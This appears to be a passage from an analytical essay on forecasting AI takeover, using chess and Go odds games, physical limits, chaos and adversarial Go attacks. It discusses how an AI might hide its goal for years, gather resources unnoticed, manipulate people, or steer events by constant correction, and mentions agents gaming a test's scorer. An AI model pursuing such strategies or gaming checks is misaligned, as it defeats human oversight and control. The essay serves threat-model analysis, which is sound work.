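Bostrom suggested, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, that people could predict the distant future by working out what the creators of the first superintelligence would value. A superintelligence with those values would have the technology to make the world fit them. The method works only if the creators can pass on their values, as IBM's engineers could when they programmed Deep Blue to win. Today's developers train their systems and cannot be sure what aims the training produces.

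A forecaster may be surer of the means an agent will use than of its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine whose purpose they cannot guess. If it contained superconducting cables, they could still tell that someone had designed it to move electricity efficiently. Instrumental convergence supports predictions of this kind, but whether an AI would expect to gain more from conflict than from cooperation still depends on its goal.

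She might also infer an agent's goal from its record. If everything it has done so far has led to one easily described result, that result may well be its goal, and she can expect its future actions to lead there too. This is reasonable for chess programs, which have no motive to hide their goal, but an AI planning a takeover would have such a motive. It could produce helpful results for years before making its attempt.

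An advantage in one domain may not carry over to another. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess and do nothing else. Even within chess, the stronger player is not stronger in every position. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an online post about Stockfish, includes an exchange about chess puzzles a couple of hundred moves long. People can see the solution because every move is forced, while the computer fails to find it among the alternatives. People are also better than Stockfish at recognising some fortresses, positions in which the stronger side cannot break through the weaker side's defence. A forecaster who relies on an AI's superiority should therefore say what it is superior at, and whether a takeover would depend on that.

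A superintelligence meets this condition by definition, because it is better than people at almost everything, including planning. But the definition can't show that any actual system meets the condition. How far and how quickly AI could surpass humans is disputed, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes clear. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that a fast leap is possible.

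The AI would also be up against far more than one person. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical match between AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, and all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day. The writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. Nobody has played this match, but it is a better comparison than a match against Kasparov alone. It still leaves out other things people could do together, such as switching off the AI.

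Chance might also matter more in the world than in chess. In the discussion under titotal's essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader argued that acting in the world is like trying to control chaos, so greater intelligence helps only "on average over a very long time". It might not decide a single contest, such as a struggle for world domination. The reader compared this to forecasting the weather a year ahead, where a brilliant meteorologist would do hardly better than anyone else.

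Repetition does make a difference. If there were no draws, a player with a 76 per cent chance of winning each game would win a 25-game match more than 99 per cent of the time, but would lose a single game about one time in four. A takeover might happen only once. But a planner, unlike someone forecasting next year's weather, can choose plans that depend little on luck and change them when something goes wrong, as the friend driving to the airport can turn round when he meets a closed road. The reader's argument is a good reason to be less confident about an AI with a modest advantage, but a weaker one if the advantage is very large.

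The starting position is what chess analogies most often leave out. Nottingham's notes contain a simple inequality that helps here. Let *E* be an event that two agents both want, and let *π*<sub>A</sub> and *π*<sub>B</sub> be the best plans that agents A and B can come up with. If A is smarter and they have equal resources, then

*P*(*E* | *π*<sub>A</sub>) ≥ *P*(*E* | *π*<sub>B</sub>).

The inequality means that the smarter agent's plan is at least as likely to succeed as the other agent's. This is true if the smarter agent can think of every plan the other can and judges them at least as well. But it also holds if the smarter agent has a 2 per cent chance and the other has 1 per cent, and it doesn't cover agents that start with unequal resources, as an AI and humanity would. Cortés showed that a small force can sometimes win from a poor position, and games in which the stronger player starts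 with fewer pieces can show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, but neither shows that every position can be won.

People would also have some control over the starting conditions. A chess player who expects to lose to Deep Blue can decline to play, and developers who expect to lose to a superintelligence can decide not to build it, or to build it and give it very few resources. Nottingham argued that a forecast makes sense only if it states what the people making it intend to do. "A superintelligence would take over" leaves this out. A forecaster could instead estimate how likely a takeover would be if a company ran such a system on thousands of computers with open access to the internet, and how likely if it ran one copy on a single isolated machine. Her two estimates might reasonably be very different, even if she couldn't say in either case what the system would do first.

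## Setting limits on what any planner could do

A forecaster can rule out some takeover stories without knowing how a superintelligence chooses its actions. Any plan would have to obey the laws of physics, use energy and materials the AI could get, rely on information it had gathered, and act through machines or people. If a story breaks one of these conditions, the forecaster can reject it. And if people control something that every plan needs, they have some protection even against plans nobody has imagined.

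A limit is useful only if it would constrain the planner in practice. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, but light can travel halfway round the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so this limit is unlikely to protect anyone from an AI.

### What every plan needs

A superintelligence might refine our physics, but *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that it very probably would not overturn the laws we already know. It would still have to get its energy from somewhere and move it to where it was needed. An engine that runs on heat, for example, can turn at most

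1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub> / *T*<sub>hot</sub>

of that heat into work, where *T*<sub>hot</sub> and *T*<sub>cold</sub> are the temperatures it works between, measured from absolute zero. For an engine working between 900 and 300 kelvin, the limit is two-thirds. If the best existing design manages 40 per cent, no future design running between those temperatures can get more than about 1.7 times as much work from the same fuel. The forecaster knows this without having any idea what the better engine would look like.

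The same post suggests that people will probably have at least considered any energy source a superintelligence might build. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the laws of physics, which limit what a machine can do whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use physical limits to predict what an AI would achieve, as well as what it could not. Their book includes a story in which a superintelligence pushes its technology as far as physics allows. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they admit that the particular devices are speculative, but they think it is easier to predict that the technology would come close to the physical limits. Their prediction is plausible for an AI that has already won and has plenty of time and materials, but a forecaster can infer very little from it about what the same AI could build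 in its first month, when people might still be able to stop it.

New technology usually has to go through tests. In a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI, one participant imagined a million AIs designing a rocket while thinking 100 times as fast as people. They would soon have a design, but someone would still have to build the rocket and fly it, because every simulation leaves things out and only a test can show whether it left out something important. If a project needs *T* years of thinking and *E* years of experiments, and the AI thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the project takes

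*T*/*s* + *E*

years. Suppose that people would need eight years of thinking and two of experiments. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would finish in about two years and a month, and no amount of extra speed would get it below two years.

A reader replied that engineers know enough from past work to get a new skyscraper right the first time, without putting one up to see whether it falls down. An AI could use the same records, and it would stay ahead of people if it needed few enough tests. It could also run many tests at once. So *E* can shrink too, probably a lot in fields that people already understand well, and much less where the process itself is slow, as with the long-term effects of a drug. The forecaster can be confident that some experiments take time, but a claim that a given technology would take an AI ten years needs separate support.

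Participants also disagreed about how easily an AI could gather information. Much of what an organisation knows is scattered among its employees, and they could not put some of it into words. A company would probably become suspicious if a stranger began asking all its staff oddly specific questions. But another reader suggested that large organisations are not very good at spotting fraudulent messages. Staff might also be less suspicious of questions from an AI that already worked for the company.

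### Chess without a queen, a rook or a knight

Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for a bad position by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, played such games against Stockfish 14, which would almost never lose to a player of that level from the normal starting position. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, it won about half. Without a rook, it won about 20 games before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one.

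titotal's strategy was to swap pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a player with a full set has 39 points of material and one without a queen has 30. Once all the bishops and knights are off the board, the totals are 27 and 18, so a lead of 30 per cent has become one of 50 per cent and the engine has fewer ways to set traps.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used chess ratings to reach a similar conclusion. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, losing a queen should lower AlphaZero's rating from roughly 3500 to 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it.

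Stockfish and AlphaZero were designed for even games. Since about 2023, volunteers have been adapting another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with a handicap. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Leela, playing without its queen, had been beating some of the fastest players on the website Lichess in one-minute games. Players did better with more time. Kaufman wrote in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that Levy Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster), won a five-game match against Leela when it played without its queen.

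Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games, played for cash prizes, in which club players and masters had 90 minutes each and most had an extra rook. In a later challenge, Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 of these games, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names only one player who came out ahead, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong.

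| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time for each human player | Leela's result | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Players above 3000 on Lichess's scale for very fast games | 1 minute | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses | 81% |
| Queen | Levy Rozman, international master | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | Lost 3–2 | 40% |
| Queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 at blitz | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 20–14 | 41% |
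| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 8.5–0.5 | 94% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster, 2473 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses | 44% |

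(Lichess ratings run well above official ones, so the 3000 in the top row is not comparable with the other figures.)

From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess a player needs a rating of about 2400 to score half the points with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight, a difference of about 200 points. Extra time made a much larger difference. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the three-minute games but 2321 in the 90-minute ones, almost 600 points lower, although it moved quickly in both. A forecaster who counts only each side's resources may therefore be leaving out something more important, which is how long people would have to react.

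The humans also had to use their advantage well. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

Leela's newer versions could manage handicaps that had been too large for an earlier one. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat it at knight odds, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, won one game, lost six and drew seven. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the improvement came from a network trained specially for the handicap. A reader of titotal's essay explained why this helps. Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly. A player without a queen would lose to such an opponent whatever they tried, so Stockfish gives up most of its chances to attack. The new versions of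 Leela choose moves for play against a strong human who makes mistakes, and they look for positions in which those mistakes are likely.

titotal had therefore measured what Stockfish could do without a queen, which was less than what a chess program could do. The prediction about grandmasters may still hold in slow games, but against a program trained for the purpose it looks badly wrong at one minute each. Even so, skill runs out eventually. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. This player's explanation was that Leela had too few pieces left to have many moves to choose from. If that is right, people could weaken a superior planner by reducing its options, even if they could do nothing about its intelligence.

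### What the chessboard leaves out

Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers trained each Leela network on 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically between a handicapped program and one that imitated humans. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover in simulation, but it could not get comparable practice on real civilisations beforehand.

Chess has no secrets, new technology or betrayal, and titotal points out that all three would favour the more intelligent side. But humanity's lead in resources could be far larger than a queen, especially if people discovered a hostile AI while it still depended on them for electricity. Nobody knows how to convert armies and power stations into chess pieces, so we can't use these games to predict who would win. They are still good evidence against the common assumptions that the more intelligent side always finds a way to win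 and that the side with more resources is safe.

### Positions that nobody can win

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that some positions are hopeless even for a superintelligence. He imagines one a hundred times smarter than any human playing chess with only its king and pawns, and says that even a weak player with a full set would beat it. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks that delaying the AI by 30 seconds at the start would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently. He argues that an AI trying to conquer the world would be like a StarCraft player with a single drone on a map already covered with enemy bases.

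Hoel is certainly right that some positions are lost however well one plays. The 30-second figure is a guess, and so is the claim that an AI would start from such a position. His comparison assumes a lone AI facing all of humanity, but Cortés recruited many of his soldiers from the people he came to conquer. Hoel calls it absurd to think that a lone entity could ever win a war against humanity, but his examples better support his milder claim that nobody could conquer the world *consistently*. Even if that claim is true, an attempt with a one in ten chance of success would be alarming.

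The best reply is that a planner, unlike a chess player, can choose when to start. One of Hoel's readers thought people would more likely let AI make more and more of their decisions until they could no longer manage without it. If the AI turned out to have its own aims, people would then be in the hopeless position. A reader of titotal's essay similarly argued that no superintelligence would let people discover the fight until it was sure of winning.

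This reply is strong, but it makes preparation as important as the fight. An AI that starts in a weak position has to acquire computers, money or influence unnoticed, or at least without alarming anyone. "Humanity has all the bases" is true only as long as people keep them, so anyone using Hoel's argument should ask what would keep the AI's position hopeless next year.

### The weather next week

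Hoel asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it couldn't even predict next week's weather. The weather is the usual example of a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days. If it starts at *e*, and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches *E*, the forecast is good for

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*)

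days. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise add about 20 days. To add another 20, the forecaster has to make them a thousand times more precise again. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any system whose errors grow this way, and a more intelligent forecaster cannot escape it by thinking harder.

An AI may be able to control events that it can't predict. Another of Hoel's readers observed that nobody needs next week's weather forecast for a plan that will work in any weather. A thermostat keeps a room warm without any forecast by measuring the temperature and correcting it. An AI could steer events in the same way, but it would have to keep watching and intervening. People could stop it by cutting off either its information or its means of acting, and every correction would give them another chance to notice. They would face the same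 chaos, though, so the AI would only have to predict better or react faster than they did.

Human affairs may be even harder to forecast. *Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades scoring experts' predictions of world events. Skill improved short-range predictions, but even the best forecasters did little better than chance a few years ahead. A superintelligence might predict further ahead than Tetlock's human forecasters, but a takeover story is still very doubtful if it depends on the AI knowing exactly how an election will turn out in ten years.

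### Benthall on self-improvement

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looked for limits on prediction inside the AI. He was answering Bostrom's argument that an AI able to improve itself might become vastly more intelligent very quickly. In Bostrom's model, intelligence *I* grows at the rate

*dI*/*dt* = *O*/*R*,

where *O* is the effort that goes into improving the system and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is its resistance to improvement. A more intelligent system can put more into *O*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if *R* also rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the system makes the easy improvements first, growth settles down to a steady rate and there is no explosion.

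Benthall then asked how an AI could become better at prediction, which almost any plan requires. He represented prediction by Bayes' rule,

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* once the data *D* are in. The AI can apply the rule more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve *P*(*H*), its belief before seeing any data, except by luck, since any good reason to change that belief would itself be data. Better data would help, but the AI has to get them from the outside world. Benthall concluded that an AI could not improve its predictions very far merely by rewriting itself.

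This is a good reason to reject stories in which an AI in a sealed room deduces the state of the world by pure thought, but a much weaker reason to think that AI will stay near the human level. People may be very far below the ceiling on accuracy, and steady growth can carry a system past any given level of intelligence if it continues for long enough. Most importantly, Benthall sets no limit on data. An AI connected to the internet could collect more data, and one with money could buy faster hardware. He acknowledges that access to data and hardware depends on the AI's surroundings and that his argument is not decisive. He advises worrying less about self-improvement and more about who can store and use data, which people can at least regulate.

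### From intelligence to power

One step in Grace's outline of the usual argument is that an AI far more intelligent than people would gain more power and resources than they have because of its intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this step in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis answered that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had produced nothing similar, according to the extract in *Superintelligence 8*, the notes for an online reading group. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be to a human what a human is to a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but little control over how the mouse lives.

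Some participants in the reading group suggested that humans owe their power to culture. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but could do very little of what we can, because nobody had yet built up the knowledge. Another participant replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. They thought this suggested that human brains gave people some advantage early on.

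Davis's objection refutes the assumption that power always rises in step with intelligence. But it is less reassuring if culture explains why humans have more power than elephants. Unlike an elephant, an AI trained on human writing would start with much of our culture, and its copies could pass discoveries to one another faster than people can.

*Playing in the dark* argues that even great skill makes little difference in politics. A strong poker professional's edge over a competent player is about 5 per cent of the money wagered, and luck outweighs it until they have played roughly 100,000 hands. History happens only once, so skill has no such chance to outweigh luck. Some disputes may also have no clever solution. The Vatican and the Chinese Communist Party both claim the right to appoint Catholic bishops in China, and the post's writer cannot think of any mechanism, even one designed by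 a superintelligence, that would settle the matter. In Vietnam, the brilliant analysts Robert McNamara brought into the US Defense Department improved the numbers they tracked while their side lost the war.

The quarrel over bishops is hard to settle because a solution would have to satisfy both sides, but an AI that wanted control could support whichever side was more useful or ignore the dispute. A poker player with a small edge can avoid staking everything on one hand. Similarly, an AI with many copies might make thousands of small gains in markets or in private conversations, and the persuasion experiments suggest that skill matters a good deal in conversation. Vietnam is better evidence of a real limit, because a planner that tracks the wrong thing can go wrong however well it reasons, as the OpenAI agents did with their test's scorer.

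### Firm limits and provisional ones

Some limits look firm because they rest on a theorem. Mehmet Ismail's *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022) defines a superhuman AI as one that no human ever outperforms in any game of a certain class, and proves that no such AI can exist. The counterexample is a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payout grows as long as they continue, but each player does better by stopping just before the other would. A person who can read the AI's strategy in its program can therefore stop at the best moment and outperform the AI.

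The proof assumes that the human can read the AI's strategy and respond to it rationally, while the AI cannot predict the human. Ismail says the result need not hold if any one of these assumptions fails. Even with a complete copy of a modern AI system, people cannot simply read its strategy from the billions of numbers that make it up, so the theorem could be correct without protecting anyone.

Hoel appeals to mathematics too, mentioning P ≠ NP, roughly the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a solution would be easy to check. Most experts believe it, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no method can solve every case of these problems quickly and exactly, but a planner can often make do with an approximate answer or look for a way round the problem, such as stealing the key to a code it can't break.

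A forecaster can judge how firm a limit is by asking what would have to change for it to fail. If a law of physics would have to change, she can rely on the limit. Many of the most useful limits would fail if people made a different decision, such as connecting an isolated machine to the internet, so she should state in her forecast which decision she is assuming. If a limit rests only on what the best people or programs have managed so far, a better planner might exceed it, as the chess engine Leela did at knight odds within a year.

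| Limit | What it excludes | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|
| Known physical laws | Faster-than-light signals, energy from nothing, engines that exceed the heat limit | Very sure, though many of these limits are far beyond present technology |
| Energy and materials | Plans that need more than the AI can obtain | Sure that every plan needs some, unsure how little would be enough |
| Information from outside | Learning by thought alone what the available data do not reveal | Sure, but the AI might infer far more from the same data than people can |
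| Time for experiments | Instant results where existing data cannot replace a test | Sure that some tests take time, unsure how many an AI would need |
| Chaos | Detailed long-range forecasts of systems such as the weather | Sure for the weather, less sure for politics; steering by constant correction remains possible |
| People or machines to act through | Physical effects by an AI that nobody obeys and that controls no equipment | Sure, for as long as people keep it in that condition |
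| A bad starting position | Victory from positions that are lost against the actual opponents | Sure that such positions exist, very unsure whether an AI would be in one |
| Luck in a single contest | A guarantee of success in one political gamble | Fairly sure, but a planner may be able to avoid such gambles |
| The best performance so far | Nothing by itself | Not a reliable limit on a better planner |

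## Plans that people could not invent, recognise or understand

Physical limits and a bad starting position rule out some plans, but they leave a superintelligence with many others that nobody has listed. People who call such plans inconceivable may mean that nobody has happened to think of them, that nobody who saw them would believe they could work, or that nobody could understand them even with a patient explanation. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another.

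An *unthought-of* plan is one that people would accept as soon as someone described it, like most of the good chess moves a club player misses. An *unrecognisable* plan would look useless even with every step written out, because it relies on facts the reader doesn't know. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how to cool a house. He might suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. If he saw exact drawings of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything unless he was told how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. An *incomprehensible* plan is one that people could not understand even if it were explained to them, just as a chimpanzee could not understand an explanation of the air conditioner.

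In symbols, let *π* be a plan that would in fact work, *K* what the observer knows, and *F* the background facts he lacks. The plan is unrecognisable to him if

*P*(success | *π*, *K*) is low but *P*(success | *π*, *K*, *F*) is high.

It is incomprehensible if he could not take in *F* however well someone taught him.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot list its effective options. In the ordinary, or weak, form, the agent only needs to have plans that people haven't thought of. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an AI *strongly* uncontainable in a domain if people don't know all the domain's rules and might not recognise the AI's solution even if someone told them in advance. Plans that people could not understand would go further still, and *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence would have any. Even weak uncontainability differs from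 the condition in Yampolskiy's proof, which concerned predicting an agent's exact action.

### Rich domains

Whether an AI could have plans of these kinds depends on the domain it is acting in. *Rich domain*, another reference entry, calls a domain rich relative to our intelligence to the extent that it has too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies, and we can't easily use what we know of its workings to prove that a given result is out of reach. Its examples, from poorest to richest, are noughts and crosses on paper, chess, Go, noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

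Real-world noughts and crosses ranks above Go because a player could distract or bribe the opponent. *Real is rich* makes the same point about chess. Someone at a real board can annoy the other player, offer him sweets to lose or switch the pieces while he isn't looking, and none of this appears in the rules.

According to Arbital, a domain is rich only if extra thought leads to better results, however many possibilities it contains. A long random password could be any of a vast number of strings, but if a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, being more intelligent doesn't help someone guess it.

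Knowledge of a domain can sometimes rule out a result. Chemists understand reactions well enough to say that no ordinary reagent will turn lead into gold, and according to *Strong uncontainability*, this should hold even for an arbitrarily intelligent agent. But nuclear reactions can turn one element into another, so this knowledge doesn't show that making gold is impossible. The entry also mentions that we see no sign of aliens, which is weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow faster-than-light travel.

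According to Arbital, superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies cognitive uncontainability. The persuasion experiments show that this depends on how specifically one describes the options. Nobody could have predicted the exact messages the AI sent when it beat the champion debaters, but any debater could have named its method, which was to make many factual claims. Such a general description may be enough to decide what to guard against.

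People could also try to put an AI in a less rich domain by restricting what it can affect. But an AI has to communicate with someone to be useful, and human psychology is a rich domain. *Strong uncontainability* asks, but does not answer, whether people under the best conditions could be more like 20 or 80 per cent confident that they had contained an AI with no rich way to communicate.

### Move 37

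In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Move 37 of the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind and the program was surely creative.

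After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board were empty, so someone picking one at random would have chosen AlphaGo's about once in 325 tries. If Google's figure is right, a human player was about thirty times less likely to choose it, because human players had learned habits that steered them away from the move.

In the fourth game Lee won with move 78, to which Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000. So a move can be extremely unusual and still be one a person could invent. These two moves are famous because they worked, whereas most moves that strong players almost never make are bad.

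Players could study move 37 once they had seen it, and professional play has since become more like engine play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured this change in games from 1980 to 2026 in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They used an engine to estimate who would own each part of the board at the end, then added stones at random to see which parts changed together. They called a position tense when many parts depended on one another, so that a single move could affect several fights. Professionals after 2016 kept more tension on the board than their predecessors, almost as much as Leela Zero, a strong open-source engine.

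AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause, since the rise began around 2008, when much weaker programs were improving. Humans still make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low. People can apparently learn to aim for the same kind of position as an engine even if they can't handle it as well.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for chess ideas that the program AlphaZero had and people lacked. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers for positions in the line of play AlphaZero preferred with those for positions in lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

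The researchers kept a candidate concept only if a less trained version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than it fit grandmasters' games. They then tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

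| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to move a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreat the bishop on the next move. The advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis. This player had not thought of the plan, but easily appreciated it once it was explained.

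Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only four players and no comparison group. In their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues accept that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They also report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose another, which means they had thought of the best move without recognising it as the best.

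The study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the researchers kept only concepts that could be taught. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Many of those were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but the filter would also have removed any concept too strange to teach.

### How a bad Go player beats KataGo

A surprising strategy can come from a mind that is no stronger than its opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public and much better than any human. The attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats, and could check how the copy would respond in any position. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

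The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. According to the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until a move or two before the capture, when it is far too late to save the stones. Yet the attacker loses to most amateurs. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the attacker convincingly in a game published in *Human games*. Human experts can learn the ring attack and use it against KataGo.

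KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its training games from positions that contained such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and another, which consisted of nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. Both defences worked well against the attacks KataGo had trained on. The researchers then trained new attackers.

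| Version of KataGo | New or original attack | KataGo's search per move ("visits") | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, undefended | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with further training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
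| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect the weakness comes from training by self-play, in which a program only plays against an opponent with the same blind spot. Humans see only slight differences between the rings and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

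KataGo knew the rules and could see every stone, but it did not recognise a plan that experts can explain to novices. A strong player can therefore fail to recognise a plan that is obvious to a much weaker one. So an AI that wins by bizarre means may have found a particular weakness in its opponent without being more capable in general.

A superintelligence might have blind spots, which gives people some hope. But Wang's team could practise as often as they liked on a copy of KataGo that never changed, and people are unlikely to get that chance against a superintelligence that was trying to prevent it. An AI looking for weaknesses in people would also lack exact copies of them to practise on, though it might talk with millions of people.

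### Free mayonnaise

*The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI's winning plan for a takeover would probably be simple and look stupid. In its example, you get a phone call offering free mayonnaise if you follow a couple of simple steps, and the next day you are in some sort of mayonnaise cult, breaking into a military armoury in Mexico. The post compares this to chess computers, which beat people with moves that were understandable but ugly. It also argues that so many strategies look stupid to humans that the AI's is likely to be one of them.

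The post usefully corrects forecasters who assume that a superior plan must involve dazzling technology. One commenter added that people often avoid undignified strategies because they want to impress others, but an AI might not care how it looked.

But we can infer little about which strategy an AI would choose from the number that look foolish, because the AI would not pick at random. Suppose a million possible plans look foolish and ten of them would work, while a hundred look sensible and twenty of them would work. A third of the working plans then look foolish, yet a foolish-looking plan has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, compared with 1 in 5 for a sensible-looking one. These invented figures show that many winning plans can look foolish even if almost all foolish-looking plans fail.

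The fact that a plan looks foolish is not evidence that it works. If a very capable planner chose the plan, that would be evidence, as it was when Deep Blue made a surprising move, but only if the planner really was capable and the observer was right about its aim. In Go, a feature of expert play can also come from a player with no skill. The study by Cerioli and colleagues found that modern professionals kept more tension on the board than earlier ones, but that a program placing its stones at random kept the most tension for most of the game.

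The chess evidence is also doubtful. Another commenter replied that old engines played ugly moves because of their limitations and won because they calculated better than people. AlphaZero's games, by contrast, are beautiful. If a takeover resembled early computer chess, the AI would use unremarkable strategies and carry them out almost perfectly, which is closer to what happened in the persuasion experiments. Someone else thought that an AI would avoid plans that depend on a network of manipulated people, as the mayonnaise cult does, because too much could go wrong by chance.

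Better play can look aimless to people, rather than beautiful or foolish. One reader pointed to a chess endgame where a computer database found a forced checkmate in 262 moves. According to a description quoted in the discussion, a grandmaster understands these moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. People usually break a problem into smaller goals because they can't calculate all the way to the end. A computer that has worked out every position doesn't need smaller goals, so its moves may not seem to be leading anywhere.

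### What the tenth century could not have listed

The strongest argument that a superintelligence's plans could be unrecognisable comes from history. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, but if they had tried to list everything the twentieth century could do, they would have left out most of its technology. They would not have believed that much of it could work, even if they had seen the designs. *Strong uncontainability* asks why we think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

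The comparison is good evidence that unrecognisable means exist, but much weaker evidence of how soon an AI could find them. People needed a thousand years of experiments to get from diverted streams to air conditioners. An AI would start with everything we have published, but it might still need to run slow experiments. The comparison also doesn't show that a takeover would need such means. Twentieth-century rulers had aircraft and radio, but they still took power with the help of bribes, alliances and frightened officials, all of which a tenth-century courtier would have understood.

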